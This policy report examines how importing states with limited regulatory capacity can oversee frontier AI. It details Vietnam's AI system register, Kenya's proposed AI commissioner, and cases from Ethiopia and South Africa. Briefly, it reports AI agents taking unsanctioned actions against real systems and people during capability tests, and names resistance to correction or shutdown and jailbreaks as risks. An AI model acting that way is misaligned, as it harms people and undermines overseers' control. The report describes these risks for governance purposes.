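# Frontier AI oversight in jurisdictions with little regulatory capacity

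## What regulatory capacity is and why frontier AI strains it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer tunes on text, images and code in a data centre. A single general-purpose model can, for example, write software, translate a contract and answer a question about a rash. A system is a product that runs on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts loan applications.

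Very few organisations can build a frontier model. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, place most frontier development in the United States and China. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere also train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies' models below the 10^26 training operations at which California's frontier AI law starts to apply. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, a few companies and countries control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data that frontier development needs.

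Nearly every state is therefore an importing state, one whose people use frontier models developed elsewhere. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), which includes a chapter on this concentration, argues that developing countries don't need to build such models to benefit from them, but must adapt what they import to local languages, institutions and data. They also need some way to check the models. A government has to decide whether a model is safe enough for its hospitals, banks and teenagers, but the people who know most about that model work for a foreign company, in California or Hangzhou for example.

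### How a model reaches an importing state

The simplest way for someone in Zambia, for example, to use a frontier AI model is through an app or website. The question they type goes to the developer's servers, usually in another country, and the answer comes back without any Zambian company having to take part.

Developers also sell access through an interface, usually called an API, which lets a programmer send text to the same servers from inside other software. A Zambian firm can use an API to build its own product, say a tutoring service in Bemba, and sell it under its own name. The firm is then the provider of the tutoring system, and a school that uses it is the deployer. Finally, some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with suitable hardware can download these open-weight models and run them without telling the developer or the government.

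The routes differ mostly in whom a regulator can summon. The tutoring firm has an address and a bank account in the country, but the app's developer may have neither. Downloaded weights may have hundreds of users and no responsible company, and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also train the copies further. The World Bank warns that such fine-tuning can undo a model's built-in protections, so a regulator may learn little about the version in use from a safety test of the original. According to the same report, the open share of newly released "notable" models has fallen steadily since 2020. The supply of new open models may therefore be shrinking, but existing copies remain in circulation.

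Governments also use foreign models, and a ministry can come to depend on one before anyone there has approved it. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a survey of 60 economies, found that officials often use AI informally and that their access to it outpaces formal guidance.

### The six parts of capacity

Regulatory capacity consists of a regulator's staff, expertise, money, legal powers, access to information, and leverage over the companies it oversees. A shortage of one can make the others useless, so describing capacity as a single quantity, high in rich states and low in poor ones, is only roughly right on average.

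A regulator can have plenty of staff and still lack technical expertise. An office of twenty lawyers can handle complaints but have nobody who could design a test of whether a model helps an attacker hack a power company. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) includes a state's own technical and domain expertise among the things it needs to govern AI, but cautions that a list of a country's research institutions doesn't measure the quality of their research.

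Both cost money, as does computing time. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* is about industrial policy, for which high public debt leaves governments little room, but a regulator's budget comes out of the same treasury. Costs also vary enormously with what a state wants to control. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on states without frontier capability, puts domestic infrastructure for running open-weight or licensed models in a cost bracket that reaches hundreds of millions of dollars. It puts national control of data, with the legal authority that goes with it, in a "modest" bracket.

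Legal powers, such as the right to demand documents, order a test or impose a fine, are thus fairly easy to create. Using them is harder. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of disinformation law around the world, concludes that formal powers alone do not indicate enforcement capacity, and lists staffing, funding, technical expertise and caseloads as things to measure separately. Even the European Union, which has far more of all four than most states, took almost two years after opening proceedings against the social network X to issue its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms.

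Regulators have particular trouble getting information about frontier models because the developer holds the training data, the weights and the results of its own safety tests. Komaitis (2026) warns in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. Regulators in small markets may get less evidence than those in large ones. Schwab and colleagues recount an argument by Christoph (2026) that a provider can sell an identical model everywhere, but give full documentation to European customers and the bare minimum to the rest. Keeping two sets of documentation costs the provider little.

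Leverage is whatever makes a company comply when it would rather not, such as a market too large to give up, a local subsidiary, or assets a court can seize. States without a frontier developer govern models made by companies they "cannot license or tax", as Schwab and colleagues put it. The ITU similarly says that governments often lack the power people attribute to them.

In 2025 Ethiopia had an unusual mix of these parts, with money, staff and some expertise in one institute but no AI-specific legislation. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) describes an Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute that reports directly to the prime minister and develops its own tools, including a breast cancer detection system and software for Ethiopian languages. The July 2025 federal budget gave it 1.13 billion birr (about $7.7 million), 42% more than the year before. The institute's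 engineers could study a foreign chatbot, but although Ethiopia had a data protection law, it had no AI statute under which anyone could demand the maker's test results. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which covers Ethiopia among other countries, sensibly treats a regulator's statutory powers, its guidance and enforcement decisions, and a dedicated budget as separate indicators.

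### Four tools and what they use up

Registration is a duty to give a regulator specified information about a model or system, usually before anyone offers it to the public. Vietnam's AI law includes such a register. To run a register, a regulator needs a few clerks, a database, the legal power to demand filings, and enough leverage to make foreign companies file. It also needs expertise to check whether the filings are true, but a register can operate for years without that expertise.

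A compute threshold applies extra duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOPs and California at 10^26. Comparing a model's training compute with the threshold takes almost no staff, but the developer holds that figure, so the regulator needs access to information and, if the developer won't answer, leverage.

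Evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluating dangerous capabilities is the most demanding regulatory tool because it requires specialists, computing time and the developer's cooperation. Reliance means giving significant weight to another regulator's assessment while still making one's own decision. A regulator that relies on others needs less expertise, staff and money, but it needs a foreign regulator that has assessed the model, access to that assessment, a legal basis for using it and someone who can judge whether the results apply locally.

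Some useful evaluations are much less demanding. The World Bank describes a study in Bangladesh that tested whether machine learning on phone records could identify poor households for aid. Researchers collected detailed data on 5,000 households, trained the model on one part of the sample and tested it on the other. Its error rate was about 20 percent higher than that of a conventional proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from visible signs such as its housing and belongings. A result like that could justify not deploying the tool. The model was far from the frontier, but the same approach should work for a frontier model inside a local product. The tester needs realistic local data and a pass mark fixed in advance, but not the model's weights. The testing would need to be repeated, because consecutive versions of a generative model can respond differently to the same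 prompt.

### Local harms and cross-border harms

Many harms arise where people use a model. For example, a tutoring service might give wrong answers in a language that is rare in the training data, or a bank's software might reject good borrowers. The provider or deployer is often in the same country as the victims and the courts. A regulator can order such a product off the market without knowing how the model works internally.

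Other harms can cross borders no matter where the developer built the model. Schwab and colleagues list help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Even if a state bans a model, an attacker abroad could still use it against the state's power company. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, attackers get frontier-derived capabilities through open weights and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

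AI models can also cause harm across borders before they are released as products. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (a government testing body) and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A register of products on sale in Zambia would not cover a model still being tested in London.

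Sexual imagery of children falls under both headings. Whether a model can generate it depends on the training data and safety tuning, so the developer's decisions apply in every country, and the images can turn up anywhere. Local police can prosecute the person who made an image, but they can't retrain the model.

How much an importing state should attempt is disputed. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues examine, thinks states without a frontier developer have little hope of constraining frontier development and should instead govern how people deploy models. That seems right for local harms, but for cross-border harms it leaves the importing state dependent on rules made elsewhere, which protect it only if developers also apply them to the models it imports. Iradukunda (2025), cited in the same paper, argues that this can happen because the safety measures in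 the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market is costly, so companies that sign will follow the code everywhere. If that holds, importing states get some protection without making their own rules, but they have no say in what that protection includes.

### How many states have binding rules, and who can audit a model

Nobody seems to have published a full count of states with binding AI rules. The widely cited Stanford AI Index tracks AI bills only in G20 states. The OECD's AI Policy Navigator profiles 89 states, but the profiles often list a state's instruments without recording what duties they impose, or on whom. Digital Policy Alert, an independent repository of digital policy changes, monitors over 60 jurisdictions (Buza and Taha, 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*) and so leaves out well over half of the world's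 states.

The best recent figures come from Schwab and colleagues, who reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and proposals of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They checked each provision for risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. No jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

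Figures on who could audit a model are even scarcer, and no worldwide number seems to exist. Almost every evaluation body in the same sample lacked the power to act on what it found. Shehu and Onunwa reported in October 2025 that 35 African countries had data protection laws, but that few countries on the continent had AI-specific regulations or regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. They did not say how many. About 34 African states outside the twenty they reviewed had released no AI policy or roadmap.

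Both sets of figures probably overstate the typical importing state's regulatory capacity. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions with large markets, regional influence or active regulators, and a state with none of these would presumably score lower.

A shortage of capacity can also show up before there is any law to enforce. South Africa published a draft national AI policy on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 10 June. News24 then found that several of the academic journals the draft cited were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, announced the draft's withdrawal on 26 April. He said in a statement that the "most plausible explanation" was that the department had included AI-generated citations without properly verifying them, according to the government news agency SAnews' *Minister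 announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

The formal steps took longer. Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026), and a gazette notice dated 12 June made it official. Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi promised in September to have a new draft by March. The public will not see it before March 2027, according to Whitehead (2026) in *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*. The country will therefore return to the comment stage at least eleven months after first reaching it.

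Six months before the withdrawal, Shehu and Onunwa had credited South Africa with policy continuity and active consultation, so it is not an obvious case of weak regulatory capacity. One bad reference list doesn't prove that the department could never oversee a model, but a developer's safety report is much harder to check.

### Why these cases

Hardly any importing state has a track record of overseeing frontier models, so the evidence comes from a small and uneven set of cases. Vietnam has a law that includes a register. Kenya has a proposal for an AI commissioner, and Schwab and colleagues rank its draft duties on providers among the most demanding in their sample. The EU has a compute threshold and a central office to apply it. Joint testing by several governments is directly relevant to the lack of evaluators, and past enforcement against foreign AI companies gives some idea of how much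 leverage a state has.

This report draws on medicines and biosafety regulation because governments faced the same shortage of regulatory capacity in those fields much earlier. East African states share the work of reviewing medicines, and the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms, provides for a state's consent before certain imports. Both have years of practice behind them, which AI law does not. They are still an imperfect analogy for AI, because a customs officer can't hold a download at the port the way they can hold a crate of seed.

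Vietnam and the EU also have more capacity than most importing states. The EU is one of the largest markets in the world, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* lists Vietnam in the World Bank's upper-middle income group. Zambia may lack the staff to run a scheme that works in Vietnam or the EU, and it will almost certainly be unable to run one that the EU itself cannot staff.

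## Vietnam's register of AI systems

Vietnam has a binding AI law and a working portal for registering AI systems, which probably puts it ahead of most importing states. The National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), No. 134/2025/QH15, took effect on 1 March 2026. It covers Vietnamese companies and foreign companies active in Vietnam, but not AI used only for defence, security or cryptography.

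The National Assembly left most of the detail to the government, which supplied it in stages. Decree 142, which explains how to classify and notify a system, took effect on 1 May. The list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August, and the portal opened on 28 August, almost six months after the law came into force.

### From classification to inspection

Before launching an AI system, the provider must classify it into one of three risk levels, even if someone else built it. A high-risk system could do significant damage to life, health, people's rights or national security. A medium-risk system could confuse or manipulate users because they don't realise they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content. Everything else is low risk. A provider that can't decide on the level may ask the Ministry of Science and Technology for guidance.

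Providers of medium-risk and high-risk systems then prepare a dossier and notify the ministry through the portal, again before launch. Tilleke's *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), a law firm's guide to Decree 142, describes this as a self-declaration. The portal automatically issues an identification code and an electronic confirmation, so no official has to read the filing first. Providers of low-risk systems don't have to file, although the law encourages developers to publish basic information about them.

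High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks them against the duties in Article 14 of the law. These include managing risks, controlling the quality of training and test data, keeping technical documents and logs, and designing the system so that a human can intervene. A registered or recognised outside body must assess some systems, while providers of the rest can do the assessment themselves or hire such a body. Any high-risk system that changes significantly must be assessed again.

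Inspection is the last step, and its intensity depends on the system's risk level. Officials inspect high-risk systems periodically, or when they see signs of a violation. They supervise medium-risk systems through reports, sample tests and independent assessments, and look at low-risk ones mainly after an incident or complaint. If a declaration is found to be wrong or dishonest, the authorities can demand a new classification or more documents, or suspend the system.

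### The 46 high-risk systems

The law defines high risk so broadly that a hospital and a ministry could disagree about whether a system qualifies. Decree 142 makes the definition much narrower. *How are artificial intelligence systems classified?*, a legal advice column by Nam Dương in the newspaper Lao Động, quotes Article 6, under which a system counts as high-risk if it is on a list that the prime minister issues.

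*Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), from Vietnam's Prime Minister and dated 30 June, has 46 entries in six sectors. According to MLex's *Vietnam releases official list of high-risk AI systems* (2026), 31 are in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in litigation.

Of the transport entries, 25 deal with aviation, including software that assigns boarding gates or calculates how much fuel a plane needs. These make up more than half of the list. It's hard to believe that aviation accounts for that much of Vietnam's high-risk AI, and the imbalance probably reflects how thoroughly different officials filled in their parts of the list.

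Most entries apply only when a system acts without a human's approval. Lending software, for example, is on the list if it makes the final decision on loans above a size set by the central bank, with no independent approval by a credit officer. A bank can therefore get its software off the list by having an officer sign off on each loan. An inspector would have to decide whether an officer who approves every recommendation in five seconds is giving "independent approval".

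No entry in the register covers the capabilities of a general-purpose model, such as helping with a cyberattack. The closest match for a product built on a frontier model is probably an education entry, which covers systems that provide self-study material for the school curriculum, use learning content from uncontrolled sources and operate on a large scale. A tutoring service that runs on a foreign chatbot model could well qualify, since the tutoring company does not control the model's training data.

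Only six of the 46 systems need certification by an outside body. Four of these make or carry out decisions in ethnic and religious affairs, such as stopping someone's benefits on suspicion of fraud. The fifth is a robot that treats patients without a clinician confirming each adjustment, and the sixth is large-scale biometric identification for public interest lawsuits. Providers of the other 40 can assess their own systems.

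Providers and deployers of listed systems that were already running on 15 August 2026 must comply before 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and before 1 March 2027 in other sectors. The deadline is also 1 March 2027 for systems launched in the six months after 15 August. An exam-marking system launched in October 2026 therefore has a deadline six months earlier than one that was already running in July. None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so there is no record yet of how well the high-risk rules work.

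### Registering systems but not models

Under Article 6 of the decree, classification applies to AI systems, and to an AI model only when it is a component of a particular system. A foreign developer that only sells API access in Vietnam therefore has nothing to classify or notify. If thirty Vietnamese companies build products on its model, the register could have up to thirty entries for those products but none for the model itself. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to notify it of their largest models.

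Vietnam has good reasons to register systems rather than models. Officials in Hanoi can assess whether lending software treats Vietnamese borrowers fairly, but they would struggle to say anything useful about a frontier model in general. A system's provider is also more likely than the model's developer to have an office in the country. The approach works for local harms, but it does very little about the dangerous capabilities of the underlying model, which are the same in all thirty products built on it.

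A developer can still become a provider by offering its chatbot to people in Vietnam under its own name. The chatbot is then a system, and the developer has to classify it. It would probably be medium risk, because people can easily mistake its text and images for human work.

The law's definition of a developer includes anyone who fine-tunes a model and directly controls its parameters. A Vietnamese company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further is therefore also a developer, and may be the only developer of that model that an inspector can visit.

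### A hospital tool on a foreign model

Suppose a software company in Hanoi sells an assistant to a Vietnamese hospital. The assistant reads a doctor's notes, suggests diagnoses and drafts a letter for the patient. Each request goes through an API to a frontier model on an American developer's servers.

The Hanoi company is the provider, so it has to classify the assistant and submit any required filings. The hospital is the deployer and can adopt the company's classification. If the hospital had ordered the tool and put it into service under its own name, it would be the provider and have to file.

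Quite possibly, nobody has to file. The two healthcare entries on the high-risk list both cover robots that operate on or treat patients, not software that suggests a diagnosis. The assistant may not be medium risk either. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, the decree exempts systems that don't interact with the public or provide content to it, directly or through third parties. A tool that only doctors see appears to fit that exemption, although the letter that goes home with the patient might disqualify it. If the company decides that the assistant is low risk, the ministry may never be told about it.

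If the company then adds a chat window where patients describe their symptoms before an appointment, some patients could think a nurse is answering. The assistant is now much more likely to be medium risk, and the company has to file.

According to Tilleke, the dossier describes the system, its purpose, where it will run, whom it affects, its main input data and the measures for managing risk. The provider generally doesn't have to hand over source code, model parameters, raw training data or protected confidential information. It also doesn't have to supply anything outside its lawful access and control. If it has already written an impact assessment under Vietnam's data protection rules, it can use that instead of the dossier or combine the two.

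The ministry learns from this that the product exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it, so an official who gets a complaint knows whom to call. But the ministry doesn't know what data the model was trained on, how it performed in the developer's safety tests, or how often it gets a drug dose wrong in Vietnamese. The Hanoi company may not know either, and the decree doesn't require it to find out from the developer.

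Tilleke's summary of the dossier doesn't mention the name or version of the underlying model, though a provider could include both in its description. Requiring them would add one line to the form. If a serious flaw in a model became public, the ministry could then look up every registered product that used it.

Officials could also learn a good deal about the assistant without the American developer's help. As with the Bangladeshi test of phone records, they could try it on a few hundred realistic cases. Article 6 of the law already allows ministries to set safety and deployment requirements for AI in their own sectors, and calls for reliability "in real-world use conditions" in healthcare, so the Ministry of Health could probably require such a test without a new law.

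### When the developer updates the model

Suppose next that the American developer replaces the model behind the API with a newer one and tells nobody. The assistant looks the same to the doctors, but it now suggests different diagnoses for the same notes.

Tilleke reports that a provider in Vietnam must review and reclassify a system when a significant change materially alters its risk. Article 15 of the decree, which Nam Dương quotes in full in *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, sets a more specific duty for high-risk systems. The provider must review and update its risk management measures when the system's model, data, operation or purpose changes significantly. It may also have to repeat the conformity assessment.

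All of these duties fall on the Hanoi company, which may not know that the model has changed. Articles 10 and 14 of the law, which cover classification and the management of high-risk systems, don't require the developer to tell its customers about an update. The company could ask for advance notice in its contract, but a small customer on another continent has little bargaining power. Some developers let API customers stay on a dated version of a model, which helps until they retire it.

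Even if the company notices the update, the classification will probably stay the same, because risk levels depend mostly on what a system is for and how it interacts with people. A new model that made twice as many mistakes as the old one would not change the assistant's purpose. The duty in Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it would not cover the assistant.

The Hanoi company could catch the problem by running the same test cases every week and comparing the answers. Without such tests, the problem will be found only if someone notices the harm. Viet An Law explains that a provider must send a preliminary report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A fuller report follows within 15 days. If nobody can reach the provider, the hospital must report instead. This should work for a single dramatic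 failure, but a slightly higher rate of missed diagnoses, spread over thousands of patients, might never be recognized as an incident.

Another part of the law could stop silent updates altogether. Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister lists them for that purpose. If hospital assistants were listed, the company could no longer rely on a model on American servers. It would need an open-weight model, or a licence to host a closed one in Vietnam. A model on a Vietnamese server would change only when someone there updated it. But the developer's safety fixes wouldn't arrive automatically either, and the hospital might have to accept a weaker model.

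### What an inspector can demand

If a patient died after the assistant suggested the wrong treatment and an inspector wanted to know why, two parts of the law would conflict.

Under Article 14 of the law, the provider of a high-risk system must explain to the authorities what the system is for, how it works "at a functional description level", what kinds of data go in and how it controls risk. The provider doesn't have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms, parameters or trade secrets. Article 15 gives providers of medium-risk systems similar protection. Article 28, however, requires the organisations concerned to hand over technical dossiers, logs, training data and other necessary information during an inspection, and to do so in line with the laws on data and intellectual property.

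The articles conflict most obviously over training data, which Article 28 names and nearly every developer would call a trade secret. One way to reconcile them is to apply the protections to routine explanations and Article 28 to investigations. In Article 31, Vietnam's National Assembly also required officials to keep source code and algorithms confidential, which would make little sense if officials could never obtain them. A developer's lawyers would argue the opposite, citing the intellectual property condition in Article 28, and the wording allows either reading.

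This argument matters less in the hospital case than it seems. Even with the full training data, an inspector would be very unlikely to find out why the model recommended one drug over another. The logs are far more useful because they can show what the doctor typed and what the assistant answered. The hospital and the Hanoi company can keep those logs themselves, and the inspector could use them to run the same case again if the old version of the model is still available.

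The inspector would have to write to the American developer to learn anything about the model itself. There is a legal basis for doing so, since the law applies to foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam. But the developer may have no one in the country to receive the letter. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam, and if the system requires outside certification, they need a commercial presence or an authorised representative. Neither duty applies in this example because the developer isn't the provider and the assistant isn't high-risk.

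Frontier developers will probably avoid the stricter duty in most other cases too, because the six systems that need outside certification are mostly tools for public administration and the courts, plus one medical robot. Tilleke also noted in June that the decree leaves it unclear how the representation rule applies to AI services sold across borders. If the developer ignores the inspector's letter, the outcome depends on Vietnam's leverage over the company, such as a credible threat to block its service.

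### Is self-classification good enough?

The main argument for letting providers classify their own systems is that it requires very few officials. If 5,000 filings arrived each year and each took an official two days to check, the work would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 full-time officials. Vietnam's portal issues the code automatically, so the ministry can use its experts for inspections instead.

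Providers also know their products better than an official who has never seen them. To decide whether a product is high risk, they mostly compare it with 46 descriptions, which most companies should be able to do. The ministry is to supply an electronic tool to help with the rest, and index.vn reports that using it is optional and creates no approval step.

The law makes the provider responsible for classifying its system accurately and truthfully. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must usually compensate the victim, and can recover the money from the provider or developer if they have agreed to this. A hospital that buys a surgical robot therefore has a good reason to question its supplier's paperwork, which saves the ministry some work.

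Mistakes come to light only when someone inspects the system, complains or gets hurt. The worst mistake is for a provider to wrongly label its system low-risk. It is also the hardest to find, because the provider then files nothing and officials inspect low-risk systems least. Checking every filing on the portal would not reveal these systems, so inspectors would have to look elsewhere, for example in app stores and hospital purchasing records.

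Some providers will also be tempted to choose the lower level. If proper classification and compliance would cost 200 million dong and the chance of getting caught is one in fifty, a fine has to exceed 10 billion dong to deter a company that cares only about money. These numbers are invented, but they show why a low inspection rate needs heavy penalties. The risk of suspension or bad publicity would add to the deterrent. Honest mistakes are probably more common than cheating, and larger fines do less to prevent them.

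The law leaves administrative penalties to the government. Decree 142 has no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page from AesirX, which sells compliance software. Another legal instrument would therefore have to set any amounts.

Even the register, the cheapest part of the system, started late. Viet An Law says that organisations with AI systems from before March 2026 had to submit a notice and a transition plan on the portal before 30 June. On 5 June, Tilleke found that the portal hadn't launched and that the government had announced no formal alternative, although the decree had transitional provisions for the gap. Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026), a report in the government's online newspaper, dates the launch to 28 August, about two months after the deadline. The delay wasn't a disaster, but a poorer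 state should expect similar ones.

The newspaper lists what people can do on the portal, including register a system, report an incident and apply to test a product under supervision. It doesn't give the number of registered systems, and the ministry doesn't seem to have published one since. Even that number wouldn't show how many providers should have registered a system but didn't.

Outsiders should eventually be able to judge enforcement better, because Article 28 requires the authorities to publish inspection conclusions and penalty decisions, and the portal is supposed to carry assessment results. But according to Viet An Law, systems for the internal work of Party, political, defence and security agencies don't have to appear publicly on the portal. The number of qualified assessment bodies will also matter, because providers can't lawfully launch the six systems that need outside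 certification until one of these bodies has certified them.

### Kazakhstan's lists of trusted systems

Vietnam mostly relies on what providers say about their own systems, while Kazakhstan publishes lists of trusted high-risk systems based on paid audits. Someone other than the provider has therefore examined each listed system, which is more useful to a hospital deciding what to buy than an identification code that a portal generates automatically. This approach can also be cheap for the government, since auditors do the technical work.

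When companies must pay for the audit that gets a system listed, a system may be missing from the list only because its owner could not afford one. This is more likely for a three-person start-up than for a large bank. Vietnam's law tries to address a similar problem by helping small companies with the cost of conformity assessment. If the company that wants the listing both chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason to be lenient, and the government needs enough expertise to notice.

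An audit doesn't solve the problem of the foreign model either. An auditor in Astana could test the hospital assistant on Kazakh and Russian patient notes and find out how often it is wrong, which is more than Vietnam's filing requires. But the auditor has no more right to the American developer's training data or safety tests than the company in Hanoi does. The result also applies only to the version tested, which the developer could replace the following week.

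## Kenya's proposed AI commissioner

The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (Senate Bill No. 4), sponsored by Senator Karen Nyamu in Kenya's Senate, would create a new public official, the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. The commissioner would decide how risky AI systems are, a decision that Vietnam leaves to the systems' providers. The commissioner could also inspect systems, summon witnesses and fine companies. The bill is not law and probably won't pass in its present form.

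### Where the bill stands

The Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an official digest, dates the bill's publication to 19 February and its first reading to 2 April. The Senate's technology committee was due to report by 2 May. On 10 August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, still listed the bill at second reading, with no recorded vote.

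By mid-October the committee had rejected the bill. Members thought the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for such a young sector, according to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*. Whitehead (2026) reports a different reason in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*, dated 4 December. The committee recommended that the Senate not proceed because AI legislation should wait for a national policy. Lower fines might satisfy the October objection, but they would not address the lack of a national policy.

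The full Senate doesn't seem to have voted on the recommendation, so the bill hasn't formally failed. Kenya may still pass some AI law. Work on a national policy began in November 2025, according to CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It* (Ngugi, July 2026) described a government approach that combined a dedicated bill with tighter cybercrime law.

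### The office and its powers

The commissioner would run an independent office and serve a five-year term, renewable once. Candidates would need a master's degree, ten years' experience in a relevant field and ten years in management. The Public Service Commission would send three names to the president, who would nominate one for Parliament's approval.

Oraro's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a law firm's commentary that reproduces the bill's clauses, shows that the powers are strong as drafted. Under clause 11, officials could enter premises after reasonable notice and inspect AI systems, records or data. They could also demand documents, summon people to give evidence, issue enforcement notices and impose administrative fines in amounts set by regulations. Unlike the Vietnamese law, clause 11 has no exception for source code or trade secrets, although clause 16 would require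 staff to keep what they learn confidential.

The bill sorts AI systems into four tiers:

- **Unacceptable risk:** systems that pose severe threats, which the bill prohibits.
- **High risk:** systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration.
- **Limited risk:** systems with moderate risks.
- **Minimal risk:** systems with negligible risks.

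The high-risk tier could be very broad. If a system's sector alone makes it high-risk, a program that reminds farmers when to plant maize would be in the same tier as one that decides who gets a loan. But another clause defines high risk by the size of the danger and leaves the details to regulations, so the final scope could be much narrower. CIPIT criticizes the bill for lacking clear classification criteria based on how Kenyans already use AI. Vietnam's list of 46 systems is lopsided, but a company can check whether its product is on it.

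Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to assess the risks and the effects on human rights before deployment. They would also have to keep records, protect the systems against attack and make their decisions explainable. Providers would send the commissioner a compliance report every year.

The commissioner would maintain a public register of high-risk systems, including those that county governments use, but no clause requires a provider to register before launching. Unless the regulations added a filing duty, officials would have to fill the register from annual reports or find the systems themselves.

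The most serious offences carry a fine of up to five million shillings (about $39,000 at 129 shillings to the dollar), two years in prison, or both. They include deploying a prohibited system, skipping the risk assessment for a high-risk system, and making harmful fake images of someone without their consent. Failing to make required disclosures or obstructing the office carries a maximum of one million shillings and six months in prison. Ngugi mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, but neither is in the bill.

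The penalties clause also has a drafting error. Clause 35 creates the offences, but the penalties apply to offences "under section 34", which only requires public bodies to comply with the Act. Parliament could easily fix this. If it didn't, the first company prosecuted would have a strong defence.

### What a new office would need

The obvious comparison for the proposed AI commissioner is Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, which already registers organisations and investigates complaints. Its AI guidance doesn't give a budget, headcount or number of cases, and recent figures are hard to find elsewhere. A rough estimate of the AI commissioner's workload and resources therefore has to start from the duties in the bill.

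Suppose public bodies in Kenya use 400 high-risk systems and private companies use another 1,000. The commissioner must classify systems and review the assessments of public-sector ones. The bill doesn't specify how many private systems to audit, so assume one in ten each year. All the volumes and times in this table are invented.

| Work | Cases a year | Days per case | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
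| Classifying high-risk systems | 1,400 | 1 | 1,400 |
| Reviewing public-sector assessments | 400 | 5 | 2,000 |
| Auditing private systems | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Investigating complaints | 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Total | | | 8,400 |

At 220 working days a year, that is about 38 officials. The office would also need managers, lawyers and accountants, as well as people to supervise trials of new products and run AI literacy programmes across the country. A staff of 60 seems plausible. If each cost four million shillings a year, including office space and equipment, the annual budget would be 240 million shillings, or a little under $2 million. Ethiopia gave its AI institute about four times as much in 2025.

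The estimate depends most on how "high risk" is defined. If the definition covered 10,000 private systems instead of 1,000, auditing one in ten would take 91 officials rather than nine. A single regulation from a minister could therefore make the office's workload manageable or unworkable.

Recruiting the auditors may be harder than paying them. A country of Kenya's size can afford sixty salaries, but the auditors need to understand machine learning, and banks and software companies want to hire the same people. None of these figures include testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

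### Giving the work to existing regulators

The Data Protection Commissioner already does some of the proposed AI commissioner's work. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) explains how the Data Protection Act applies to organisations that develop, buy or use AI systems that process the personal data of people in Kenya. These organisations must register with the office, subject to certain thresholds, and assess the impact of high-risk uses. The office can issue enforcement notices, impose penalties and order unlawful processing to stop.

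People also have rights against the system's owner. In one example from the guidance, a fictional insurer uses AI to decline claims that look fraudulent. The insurer must tell the claimant that an automated system made the decision, explain the main factors and have a qualified person reassess the claim from scratch. If the claimant complained to an AI commissioner, the commissioner would have little to add.

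Under the guidance, a company that buys an imported AI service must determine whether the vendor processes personal data on its behalf and, if so, make sure the vendor is registered as the Act requires. A clinic in Mombasa that sends patient notes to a model in California might therefore have to persuade the developer to register in Nairobi. The clinic has little bargaining power, like the Hanoi software company that wanted notice of model updates.

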